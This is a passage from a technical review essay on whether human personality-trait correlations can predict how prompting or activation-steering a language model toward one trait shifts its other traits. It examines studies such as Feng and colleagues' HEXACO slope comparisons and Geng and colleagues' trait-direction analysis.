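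Social desirability bias is another possible cause of the correlations between traits. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many Big Five questions a model saw at once. When there were enough questions to make it clear that they came from a personality test, the answers shifted towards the favourable end of each trait. An equal shift in every persona would change only the average scores. The correlations rise if the shift is larger for some personas, because those personas then score higher on every desirable trait.

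Even where the broad factors look human, the finer pattern may not. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with respondents to a large American health survey on a nine-question depression scale. It holds the total score fixed to show which symptoms go together apart from general severity. Random halves of the human sample matched the full human pattern at 0.98. GPT-4o's patients matched it at 0.61, GPT-4o-mini's at 0.34 and GPT-4.1-nano's at 0.13. Part of the gap is due to the small number of simulated patients, since comparison groups of real respondents reached only 0.70 to 0.74. But the results for the two smaller models were within the range expected by chance if the symptoms had no such pattern.

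### What this does to a forecast

Suppose that each persona's score on a trait is the sum of two parts, the trait itself and a general tendency to give favourable answers. The tendency is the same for every trait, varies as much across personas as a trait does, and is unrelated to the traits. If two traits correlate at ρ among people, the scores of the personas correlate at

(ρ + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose a developer selects personas by their score on trait X, which raises the average score by two standard deviations. The forecast from human data is that the average for Y will rise by 2ρ standard deviations, but the actual change depends on the correlation between X and Y among the personas.

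| Correlation among people | Correlation among personas | Forecast change in Y | Actual change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The human data predict the right direction of change in the first row, but less than half its size. In the last row they predict a trade-off, but the model improves on both traits. If the developer accidentally selected against X, however, Y would get worse as well.

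Some of the excess comes from random error in human answers, which weakens the correlations between traits. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.5 and each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, researchers would measure a correlation of only 0.35 in people. Personas whose traits were related in the same way, but who answered with a reliability of 0.95, would show a correlation of 0.475. Before using human data for a forecast, a researcher would therefore need to correct the human correlations for error and then check whether the personas' correlations are still stronger.

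### Correlations in the prompt and correlations in the model

A persona prompt can supply the correlations that a study then finds. If GPT-4 receives the full Big Five profiles of real people and answers accordingly, its personas' traits will correlate much as those people's traits did. Such a study shows that a model can follow a profile, but it doesn't test the second premise, which is about what the model fills in when the prompt leaves most traits open.

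In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had generated earlier. They asked the models to describe the person behind each one and left the demographic details open. The models reproduced known relationships between personality and demographics, but the populations had little variety. In the main condition, 99% of GPT-4o's characters were white and about 0.1% were conservative.

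The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score on Psychoticism, a trait in Hans Eysenck's theory that covers hostility and disregard for convention. The share of GPT-4o's characters who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and the share who were progressive from 35% to 98%. GPT-3.5 described almost nobody as non-binary in either condition. Amidei and colleagues see a risk of stereotyping. For the population argument, the results show that a model can have strong associations that a human survey would not predict, and that another model from the same developer may not share them.

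### Base models and life stories

Chat models played all of these personas except those from base models. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that using chat models causes much of the reported failure. Kang describes a base model as a "mixture of voices" and says post-training suppresses much of that variety. On this view, researchers should use the base model and place a life story before the questions, so that the model answers as the person who wrote the story.

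In this method, a base model first answers open questions such as "Tell me about yourself", producing many first-person life stories. Researchers then match the stories to the demographics of a human sample and have the model answer a survey as a continuation of each story. Kang reports that the answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys were closer to the human distribution than those from earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups. With longer stories in the form of interviews, the model's answers also reproduced American partisans' tendency to exaggerate the other side's hostility.

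This reply fits the population argument well, because post-training is supposed to select from the population in the base model. It could also explain why base models failed on personality questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues gave them short biographies and instructions, and a model that has only learned to continue documents may not treat either as a description of its narrator. But Kang's main tests concern opinions and behaviour in economic games, so they don't establish that honesty and kindness correlate across a base model's characters as they do across people. Kang also counts higher internal consistency as an improvement, though it may not be one if simulated people are already too consistent.

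Chat models can also do better with richer material. *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of interviews with real people to make simulated answers more varied. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) started with questionnaires from 290 people. One model turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words, another used it to write a life story, and a third estimated the person's traits from the story alone. The estimates correlated with the original scores at 0.75 on average, compared with about 0.89 when people take a similar test twice. Because the prompts contained each person's scores on all the traits, this is evidence that a chat model can portray a given combination of traits, but not evidence of which combinations it would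 produce unprompted.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Alignment depends on what a model does, so correlations between questionnaire answers matter only if they extend to behaviour. According to Wigler and colleagues, *The Personality Illusion* (Han and colleagues, 2025) found that persona prompts changed a model's questionnaire answers but did not change its behaviour in tasks to a similar degree. Wigler and colleagues argue that the prompts' brevity may explain this result, because each was only one sentence long. The tasks were also a demanding test, since people's personality correlates with their behaviour in such tasks at only about 0.10 to 0.20.

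Yang and colleagues used situations with a better-established link to personality, keeping 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with the matching part of their BFI-2 scores, at between 0.21 and 0.54. They then measured the average squared difference between questionnaire scores and decisions in 14 models. The difference was 0.445 for people, 0.849 for Qwen3-32B and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model. It was only 0.189 for a very small Qwen3 model, but that model's answers clustered around the middle of the scale on both measures, so the close match is weak evidence of consistency. For most models, assigned personas showed up more consistently in the questionnaires than in the decisions.

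This measure compares levels, so a model could have a large gap even if its most agreeable personas also acted most agreeably. Asking models to state their traits before deciding reduced the gap in 12 of 13 models, which suggests that many can act on a persona but don't do so reliably. Wigler and colleagues found a closer link in longer texts. They rated ten features of the generated life stories, such as warmth and dominance, and nine correlated with the same features in the real participants' conversations.

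Questionnaires alone cannot show whether the tendency to give favourable answers also drives behaviour. If it affects only questionnaire answers, the excess correlations in the numerical example would not appear in behaviour, and a forecast from human data might do better than the questionnaire results suggest. If it also drives behaviour, the forecast would fail as the table shows.

### Which covariation the questionnaires measure

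Most of these studies measure covariation across personas, one of the four kinds. The experiment with a fixed first answer varies the answers of a single default character, so it measures covariation across occasions within one persona. It showed even less of the human pattern than the prompted personas did.

The 1,250 profiles in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* come from only 50 biographies, each used with 25 combinations of wording and answer format. Their correlations therefore include both differences between characters and changes in one character's answers. They are also less precise than correlations from 1,250 independent characters would be. With 50 independent characters, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.4 would typically be off by about 0.12.

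In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) instead compared separately trained models. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models without assigning a persona, and a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. Models at one end of this component were more likely to claim feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end tended to endorse socially desirable statements. When told to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other on many statements about inner experience.

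Plisiecki and colleagues think this dimension would not appear in human samples and suggest that post-training creates it, though models from the same developer differed widely. The dimension describes differences between default assistants, and the characters within a single model could still vary in more human ways. None of these questionnaire studies trains a model on one trait and then measures how its other traits change, which is what a developer needs to predict.

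## Moving one trait and measuring the others

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, come closest to using human data to predict how changing one trait affects the others. They used prompts to change one trait at a time in three models, then compared the resulting changes in the other traits with slopes from a large human sample.

### Six traits set high, low or left alone

The experiment uses HEXACO because one of its six traits, Honesty-Humility, is relevant to deception. The trait covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, while HEXACO's version of Agreeableness covers forgiveness, gentleness and patience. Checking whether raising Honesty-Humility also raises Agreeableness is therefore a rough test of whether training a model to be honest makes it kind.

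Feng and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2 to play characters with certain personality traits. For each trait, the prompt either included a short description of someone high or low in it, or left it out. A character low in Honesty-Humility, for example, flatters people to get what it wants and breaks rules for profit. The models then answered a 100-item HEXACO personality questionnaire. Their scores on a trait generally moved in the prompted direction, as expected, since the descriptions closely follow what the questionnaire measures. The informative results are the scores on traits the prompt didn't mention.

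The human data come from *The HEXACO–100 Across 16 Languages* (Thielmann, Akrami and colleagues, 2020), which analysed answers from 30,484 people. Feng and colleagues used 25,914 of these respondents. Thielmann and colleagues had tested the questionnaire for measurement invariance and found that its subscales relate to the six traits in much the same way across languages. Researchers can therefore reasonably compare correlations between traits across languages, though average scores are harder to compare.

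This matters for a slope calculated from all the respondents together, because that slope combines the association within each country with the association between country averages, by the law of total covariance. If one translation raised scores on two traits, the pooled slope would be too high even if the traits were unrelated within each country.

### Comparing whole correlation matrices

The simpler of the two tests is whether the traits correlate in the same pattern in models as in people. Six traits form 15 pairs, so each model and each human group has 15 correlations. Feng and colleagues calculated the models' correlations across prompts that combined the settings of the six traits in different ways. For the human correlations, they sampled 100 people from each of Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Turkey and the Netherlands.

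They then correlated each model's 15 values with the human ones. The correlation reached 0.432 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.056 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 0.558 between human groups. A looser measure is the share of pairs whose correlation has the same sign in both sets. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the human level on this measure, with 0.691 against 0.719 between human groups. Guessing would score about 0.5.

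The human figures are low partly because the samples are small. The appendix describes the baseline as a comparison between human subpopulations, but its bootstrap draws 200 people and splits them into two groups of 100. A correlation estimated from 100 people is typically off by about 0.1, and HEXACO traits are so weakly correlated that an error of that size can hide much of the pattern. On the paper's third measure, the distance between two matrices, sampling error alone would put two groups of 100 about 0.78 apart, close to the 0.820 reported between human groups.

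For the same reason, a model could score above the human baseline, which Feng and colleagues treat as an upper bound. When they compare two human groups, both sets of correlations contain sampling error, but when they compare a model with people, they hold the model's correlations fixed and resample only the people. If sampling error is the only reason two human groups fall short of perfect agreement, a model with exactly the average human pattern would score about 0.75, the square root of the published baseline of 0.558. DeepSeek's 0.432 is 77% of that baseline but only 58% of 0.75.

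Setting the traits independently creates another problem. Suppose two traits correlate at ρ across a model's characters. The model obeys every instruction exactly, scoring 1 for high and −1 for low, and fills in a trait the prompt leaves out with its best guess, which is ρ times the other trait. When the prompt sets both traits, their values are unrelated by design. Over the nine combinations of high, low and unset, the correlation is

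2ρ ÷ (3 + ρ²)

which gives 0.31 when ρ is 0.5. A model that had learned the human correlation perfectly would therefore appear to have a much weaker one. Shrinking every correlation by about the same proportion increases the distance between the matrices but leaves the signs and the overall pattern almost unchanged. This makes it a poor explanation for LLaMA's score of 0.056, although with six traits the shrinkage could differ from pair to pair.

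The appendix states that prompts covering the settings evenly don't resemble a natural population. It concludes from this that the test can't distinguish a model that fails to adopt the requested trait from one that adopts it but changes its other traits in a way that doesn't match the human pattern.

The abstract says that models "fail to reproduce human inter-trait covariance", while the results section says they "partially reproduce" it. The second description fits the matrix comparison better, because two of the three models have a recognizably human pattern, though the small samples make it hard to tell how close the match is. Three models are also too few to show whether LLaMA's poor result comes from its small size or from how it was trained.

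### Human slopes as forecasts

The second test is closer to what a developer would do with human data. It starts with a model's default answers, gives it a prompt that sets a single trait high or low, and measures all six traits again. Feng and colleagues express every score in human standard deviations and calculate

model slope = change in the untargeted trait ÷ change in the targeted trait

The human counterpart is the regression slope of one trait on the other across all 25,914 respondents. Because the scores are standardized on the same sample, this slope equals the correlation ρ between the two traits. The test therefore applies the persona selection model's rule that a shift of x in one trait should bring a shift of ρx in another.

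The paper doesn't print the individual slopes, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a prompt for high Honesty-Humility raises that trait by 1.6 standard deviations and Agreeableness by 0.8. The model's slope is 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. If the human slope is 0.3, the predicted rise in Agreeableness is 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the error in the slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The model's error for Honesty-Humility is the average of these slope errors across the five untargeted traits.

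Cosine similarity separately measures how closely the pattern of the model's 30 slopes (six targeted traits with five others each) matches that of the 30 human ones, regardless of their overall size. It is 1 if the two sets are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

| Model | Average error, low prompts | Average error, high prompts | Cosine, low prompts | Cosine, high prompts |
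|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

The figures for LLaMA leave out Conscientiousness. The prompt for high Conscientiousness moved that trait by only 0.008 standard deviations, and dividing by such a small change would have made the slopes meaningless.

The human slopes had some predictive value when the prompts lowered a trait. The squared cosine is the share of the squared slopes that the human pattern could account for with the best rescaling. For a cosine of 0.55 this is about 30%, so even in the better half of the results, the human pattern did not account for most of the movement in the other traits.

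When the prompts raised a trait, forecasting the other traits from the human slopes gave a larger squared error than assuming they wouldn't move, because the cosine was zero or negative. This happened in all three models, including DeepSeek, whose correlation matrix was the most similar to the human one. Raising a trait is also the case that matters most to a developer who wants a more honest assistant.

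The errors differed widely between traits, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini's error for Conscientiousness was 0.02 when the prompt lowered the trait and 1.07 when it raised it. For Honesty-Humility, the error was 0.76 with the low prompt, its worst result among the low prompts, and 0.46 with the high one. DeepSeek did better on Honesty-Humility, with errors of 0.34 and 0.27. Each result is based on 15 completed questionnaires per prompt, with only one description for each level of a trait. The published confidence intervals reflect how much a model's answers varied across repeats of the same prompt, so they don't show how much a different description would have changed the result.

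### The starting point of the forecast

High prompts might have done so much worse because of the experiment's design. The default condition has no persona, so its answers come from the Assistant. Any prompt that tells the model to act as a person with some trait also replaces the Assistant with a different character. If the Assistant is unusually agreeable, this switch alone will lower Agreeableness, whichever trait the prompt sets.

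Suppose that the switch lowers Agreeableness by 0.6 standard deviations, and that Agreeableness rises with Honesty-Humility across the model's characters at exactly the human slope of 0.3. Because the Assistant already scores high on Honesty-Humility, a prompt for low Honesty-Humility can lower the trait by 3 standard deviations, but a prompt for high Honesty-Humility can raise it by only 1.

| Prompt | Change in Honesty-Humility | Change in Agreeableness | Measured slope |
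|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | −0.9 − 0.6 = −1.5 | 0.5 |
| High | +1 | +0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | −0.3 |

The measured slopes in both rows are wrong, and the second has the wrong sign, even though the characters' traits covary exactly as people's do. Comparing the high prompt with the low one removes the effect of the switch. Honesty-Humility then differs by 4 and Agreeableness by 1.2, so the slope is 0.3, the same as in people.

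Nobody has shown that this is what happened. LLaMA's failure to become more conscientious suggests that its default answers were already about as conscientious as those of the character in the prompt, as the explanation requires. The gap between high and low prompts remained when Feng and colleagues left out the default runs one at a time, when they compared differences between groups of human respondents without dividing by the change in the target, and when they allowed for curved relationships in the human data. But all three checks measure the models' changes from their default answers, so none rules out an effect of dropping the Assistant persona. Researchers could test for that effect by adding a neutral persona, such as an ordinary person with no stated traits, and measuring changes from that persona's answers.

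If the explanation is right, the human slopes can still describe the model's characters, but developers can't make forecasts from them alone. A between-person slope estimates how far someone is likely to be from the average person on one trait, given how far they are from average on another, so it doesn't show how that person differs from an assistant that was never average. To use the slope, a developer would first have to find out where the Assistant stands among the model's characters on both traits.

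The appendix adds that the human slopes describe associations, whereas the model slopes come from changes the researchers made, so the test is not "a comparison of causal effects". This weakens the population argument less than it might seem to, because the argument is that associations among people can predict the effects of an intervention on a model. However, correlations between people cannot show whether changing one trait in a model affects a second trait more than changing the second affects the first. The human correlation between honesty and kindness is the same in both directions, but making a model more honest might make it much kinder even if making it kinder did little for its honesty.

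The results so far come from the models' descriptions of themselves. In the rest of the paper, the same personas answered questions that invite stereotypes, continued sentences about social groups and sorted words. Low Honesty-Humility gave LLaMA the highest average bias score of any condition, 54.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, so a trait prompt can change behaviour that it doesn't mention. But no persona reliably reduced bias. Results in the word task barely changed, although the models started near the maximum bias and had plenty of room to improve. The paper has no human slopes for these tasks, so they don't test the forecast.

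### Steering through internal activations

Prompts name a trait in words, and the model may respond to other meanings of those words. Activation steering avoids part of this problem because it changes the model's activations directly. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) used it to move each of the Big Five traits in 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

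For each trait, Blas and colleagues collected 500 first-person statements from someone who has it and 500 from someone who has the opposite trait. The steering direction runs from the average activation for one set to the average for the other. They looked for the layer and strength that changed the trait most while the text stayed fluent, then increased the steering from zero to that strength in ten steps. At each step, the model answered questions about what it would do in situations such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog, and they scored the answers on all five traits. One small model hardly responded to steering, which left 13 models for this analysis.

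They compared the results with a theory about how the Big Five traits correlate with each other. The theory, which goes back to John Digman's work in the 1990s, groups the five traits into two broader factors. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and describes people who get along with others, keep to their plans and stay calm. Plasticity combines extraversion and openness, and describes people who seek out company and new ideas. Both factors come from comparisons between people. They imply that agreeableness should rise with conscientiousness, extraversion should rise with openness, and neuroticism should fall as either agreeableness or conscientiousness rises.

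For each pair of traits, Blas and colleagues steered the model towards and away from each trait in turn and counted a match only if all four results had the predicted sign. The models matched in 24 of 52 cases (46.15%), and no model matched on all four pairs. Excluding the few cases with no defined result would raise the figure to just under half.

It is hard to say whether 46% is good or bad, because the rate expected by chance depends on how the four signs are related. All four would be right 6% of the time if each were an independent coin toss, and 50% of the time if a single toss decided all of them. The results for individual pairs are easier to interpret.

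| Pair | Predicted relation | Models that matched (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

Agreeableness accounts for most of the successes. Conscientious people tend to be calmer than others, but steering these models towards either conscientiousness or calm did not reliably increase the other. The 13 models belong to only four families, so they are not 13 independent tests.

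These results show the direction in which the other traits moved, but not how far. Blas and colleagues report a "leakage" index of 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for gemma-3-12b-it. They describe it as the movement of other traits per unit of steering, but they calculate it from correlations across the ten steps. A trait that rises by a hundredth of a point at every step correlates with the target just as perfectly as one that rises by half a point. The index therefore shows how consistently the other traits moved, and a developer couldn't use it to predict how far they would move.

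The scoring is another weakness. During these sweeps, simple classifiers rated each answer by how closely it resembled the statements used to define the steering directions, and they were not given the question. If the statements for two traits share vocabulary, steering towards one could raise the score for the other without changing what the model would do.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) reports a much closer match with human psychology. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find one feature for each Big Five trait in a model with 8 billion parameters. Strengthening the extraversion feature made the model better at teamwork but worse at managing details. Strengthening the agreeableness feature made it better at regulating conflict but slightly worse at tasks that required it to assert itself.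 The paper cites human studies that found similar trade-offs.

The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues measured social skills and Blas and colleagues measured the other four traits. Blas and colleagues also compared their results with the theory of stability and plasticity, which predicted the sign of every effect before the experiment began. Those predictions could fail, and they often did. Zhang and colleagues matched their results to a large and varied literature that probably also contains support for some of the opposite results. Their paper shows that steering one trait has wide and interpretable effects, but it is weaker evidence that human data could have predicted them.

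A model's traits could also move together because their directions overlap, so adding one direction adds part of another. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), one group found that steering directions for the Big Five depend on one another, but other work has combined trait directions on the assumption that they are nearly independent.

### Is steering selection or character change?

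A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can only affect which character the model plays. In *R²A*'s notation, it changes q, the probability of adopting each persona, but not P, how each persona behaves. The population argument assumes that an intervention selects among characters, and for prompting this is true almost by definition, which makes prompting the most favourable case for the argument. The poor forecasts for high prompts must therefore have another cause. Either the characters' traits don't covary as people's do, or the forecasts used the wrong starting point.

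Steering is harder to classify because it adds the same direction to the activations whichever character is speaking. The fit by Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering acts like a change in the prior, supports selection. An experiment in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) also supports it. Frising and Balcells asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick the five statements that suited it best from ten, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts. Steering could move its choices from one set to the other, but when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried.

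Selection explains this well, because a detailed description already determines which character is speaking and leaves no choice for steering to influence. If steering changed the traits of whichever character was present, the extravert should have become more reserved. But the steering may have been too weak. Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt and kept the strength low, because higher values produced gibberish. Blas and colleagues steered throughout the answer and had larger effects. They also found that combining a personality prompt with steering usually worked better than either alone, but they always pushed both in the same direction, so their results don't show which would have the stronger effect if the two were opposed.

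One of their examples fits neither description neatly. They had Llama-3.1-8B write a short essay about the film *Finding Nemo* and switched on a direction for sadism partway through. The essay began as a warm account of love and family, then described Marlin, the anxious father, as "a master of manipulation and control" who enjoys the suffering of others. It turned friendly again when the researchers changed the direction. The sadism appeared in Marlin, while the essay's narrator went on reviewing the film. This single example was chosen to show how flexible the method is, but it suggests that a trait direction can change what a text is about as well as who seems to be writing it.

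Average scores can't distinguish character change from selection. If a model's agreeableness falls from 5 to 3 under steering, every answer may have become moderately agreeable, which would look like character change, or half the answers may now come from a character who scores 1, which would look like selection. The near-straight lines that Blas and colleagues found for the steered traits are averages over many questions, so they are compatible with both. A better test would fix several characters with detailed descriptions, steer each by the same amount and look at the spread of their answers on every trait. Under selection, characters fully specified by the prompt should barely move. If they all moved, and their other traits moved with them, the relevant slopes would be those within each character, which surveys of different people can't measure.

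## Trait directions inside a model and ratings of fictional characters

A language model learns from what people write about one another and about characters they invent. If the population inside a model consists of people as writers describe them, its traits may correlate differently from those of people in a survey. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares the public's impressions of fictional characters with the arrangement of the same traits inside a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

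### Two tables of correlations

The human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters. Each volunteer rated about 20 random combinations of a character and a trait, for example by placing Hermione Granger between cowardly and brave on a scale from 1 to 100. Geng and colleagues averaged the ratings for each combination, which typically had 26, and correlated every pair of traits across 2,000 characters. If characters rated as braver also tend to be rated as more loyal, bravery and loyalty correlate positively. This is a between-person correlation with fictional characters in place of people.

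They calculated a trait direction in the model for each scale. Qwen responded to ten situations while playing characters from either end of the scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. A second model scored the responses, and the researchers kept those that clearly expressed the intended end. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two ends, as in the steering experiments by Blas and colleagues. Each direction is a list of 3,584 numbers, and two directions correlate strongly if their numbers tend to be high and low in the same positions.

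The method worked for 385 traits, which form 73,920 pairs. Each pair has one correlation in the human table and one in the model's. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between these two sets of values:

Mantel r = correlation, over all pairs of traits, between the human value and the model value

Suppose three traits have human correlations of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, and the model's values are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05. The Mantel correlation is 1, although the model's values are half as large. A high Mantel correlation therefore shows that the two patterns match, but not that the traits are as strongly correlated in the model as in people. Pairs that share a trait aren't independent, so the significance test shuffles the trait labels in one table many times and recalculates the correlation each time.

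Geng and colleagues found a Mantel correlation of 0.77, far higher than in any of 10,000 shuffles. Part of this correlation could come from near-synonyms, which any competent model would place together. When they removed pairs of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, the correlation was still 0.71.

The overlap of two directions is something like a forecast of what steering would do, because adding one direction also adds part of any other that overlaps with it. It doesn't compare personas, conversations or models, so it isn't one of the four kinds of covariation set out earlier. Geng and colleagues didn't steer the model to test whether its behaviour would follow the forecast, and they acknowledge that a matching arrangement doesn't show that the model uses it.

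### Character names in the prompts

The characters in the prompts came from the same ratings as the human table. For each trait, Geng and colleagues used the five characters with the highest ratings and the five with the lowest. If the public rates Baelish as both cunning and manipulative, his responses may be used to compute both directions. The directions will then overlap partly because the ratings do.

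The test used 220 traits for which all three kinds of prompt worked. The Mantel correlation was 0.775 when the prompt gave a character's name and the trait, 0.707 with the name alone and 0.635 with the trait alone. The squared correlation therefore fell from 60% of the variation with both to 40% with the trait alone. Some of that drop may be harmless, since names also helped the model express the traits clearly. But 0.635 is the safer estimate of what the model contributes by itself, and it is still substantial.

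The comparison without character names also leaves out many of the traits that matter most for alignment. Of 54 scales with a clearly harmful end, 18 produced too few usable responses at that end when the prompt named only the trait. None failed when the prompt also named a character. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to alignment training, which makes the model decline to act out harmful traits.

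### Two main axes and a test on dialogue

The 385 directions differ mostly along two axes. The first accounts for 37% of their variation and runs from ignorant, vague and lazy to knowledgeable, precise and diligent. The second accounts for 22% and runs from cold and cruel to warm and kind. The third accounts for less than 10%. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pair in 1968 using people's judgements of trait words, and psychologists now usually call the two dimensions competence and warmth.

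*Artificial Impressions* (2025) also found warmth and competence inside language models. Simple classifiers could recover the intended warmth or competence of a message from a model's activations, with top scores of 75 to 90 out of 100 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. Human ratings of the messages agreed with the intended traits almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The paper looked only for these two dimensions, so it can't show that they are the main ones, whereas in Geng and colleagues' analysis they emerged from hundreds of traits.

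Having two axes changes which side effects to expect, because a model could become kinder without becoming more careful. If every trait lay on a single line from good to bad, pushing a model towards any virtue would push it towards all of them. The competence axis may partly reflect style, though, because one of the scales that defines it is the size of a character's vocabulary.

To check that the directions weren't specific to the invented situations, Geng and colleagues ran quotations from 256 other characters through the model. They measured how closely the activations matched each trait direction and compared the results with the public's ratings of each character. Across all 385 traits, the median correlation was 0.33, and about 95% of the characters had a positive correlation. Across the 195 traits on which the human and model tables agreed best, the median was 0.40, and the correlation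 for Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* was 0.77. Qwen may have recognized some of the more famous lines, so the correlations may partly reflect what it had learned about the characters' reputations.

The failures were mostly characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and selfish, though the public sees him as a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious. The directions seem to capture the impression a character's words give, and a dishonest character could deliberately give a false one.

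### The dispute over systematic distortion

Geng and colleagues say that their human table measures "the shared structure of human personality impressions" and not the characters' true dispositions. The table is very stable, since tables built from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.998. But averaging over many people removes only their individual quirks. If most of them assume that brave characters are honest, collecting more ratings won't correct the assumption.

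Psychologists call a person's beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that such beliefs explain most of the correlations in personality ratings. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, observers can't remember everything other people did, so they fill the gaps by assuming that behaviours with similar meanings occur together.

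In *Personality Traits*, Romer and Revelle (1984) summarize the main evidence, which came from seven studies. Each study had three tables like those Geng and colleagues compared. The first showed which behaviours went together when observers recorded them on the spot, the second showed which went together in the observers' later ratings from memory, and the third showed how similar in meaning people judged the behaviours' names to be.

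| Tables compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings from memory and similarity of meaning | 0.75 |
| Behaviour noted on the spot and similarity of meaning | 0.26 |
| Behaviour noted on the spot and ratings from memory | 0.25 |

Two behaviors can correlate much more strongly in observers' ratings than in their daily records. In a 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp, expressing delight or disapproval loudly and talking a lot at the table correlated at only 0.08 in the observers' daily records, but at 0.92 in their later ratings.

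Jack Block and colleagues replied in 1979 that counts of simple acts are a poor measure of complex traits. Romer and Revelle pointed out that observers usually recorded only the category that best described each act, so an act recorded as dominant could not also count as extraverted, even if it was both. With eight categories that each occur once, this method gives every pair a correlation of −1/7, including pairs that mean almost the same thing. The records could therefore miss real connections between behaviours.

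They demonstrated the effect with eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about imaginary people, such as one about Rick being self-confident at a meeting. Four students chose the best category for each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight categories. Later, all the students rated the imaginary people from memory. The tables from the immediate and later judgements correlated at 0.45 for the students who had chosen one category and at 0.91 for those who had used all eight. This suggests that much of the apparent distortion came from how observers recorded behaviour.

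The experiment was very small, and its material favoured this result. The sentences already contained trait words, and every imaginary person behaved consistently, so memory could not impose a pattern that the behaviour lacked. The explanation is also less convincing for a 1980 study in which observers of a videotaped family could record several categories at once. Romer and Revelle accept that some distortion occurs. Semin and Greenslade added in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that the hypothesis ignores a difference between kinds of words. They proposed that words for specific behaviours describe what a person did in a situation, and that similarity of meaning doesn't affect judgements that use these words.

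The critics weakened the case for the strongest claim, that traits exist only in the minds of observers, but they did not show that ratings reflect only behaviour. Correlations between ratings can come from real connections between traits, from raters' shared beliefs about which traits go together, and from overlapping meanings, and the ratings alone aren't enough to separate these. Overlap in meaning is not necessarily an error, since a friendly person is less hostile almost by definition. The correlations are more doubtful for traits such as honesty and kindness, which differ in meaning but which people may expect to find together.

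### When a shared belief gives the better forecast

If writers share a mistaken belief about which traits go together, a model trained on their work may learn the belief. Suppose honesty and kindness correlate at 0.1 in people's actual behaviour, but at 0.5 across the characters in a model because writers tend to make honest characters kind. Selecting for honesty will raise kindness five times as much as the correlation in people would predict.

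Biased ratings would give the better forecast, so the systematic distortion hypothesis, though an objection to ratings as evidence about people, could be a reason to prefer them as evidence about a model. Questionnaire findings, such as those on D, are also affected. Romer and Revelle note that similarity of meaning between questionnaire items predicts how answers to them correlate. If shared beliefs cause some of that relationship, the human correlations already include part of what a model would learn from text.

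Stereotypes can also mislead a developer about whether a trait will increase or decrease. If writers tend to portray brilliant people as cold, selecting for brilliance could make an assistant colder even if intelligence and warmth are unrelated in real people. When Amidei and colleagues raised the Psychoticism scores of GPT-4o's characters, the characters became far more likely to be non-binary, which suggests that a model can have associations of this kind.

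The Mantel correlation of 0.77 fits the idea that Qwen learned beliefs about how people's traits go together, but it would also fit a model that had learned how those traits actually go together. To tell these apart, researchers would need a third table for the same traits, based on how real people behave. They could then check whether the model's table was closer to that one or to the table based on ratings.

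### Personality adjectives in language models

The lexical hypothesis holds that people create words for the differences between people that matter to them. Psychologists developed the Big Five largely by asking people to rate themselves and others on long lists of adjectives. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tried to recover the Big Five structure without raters.

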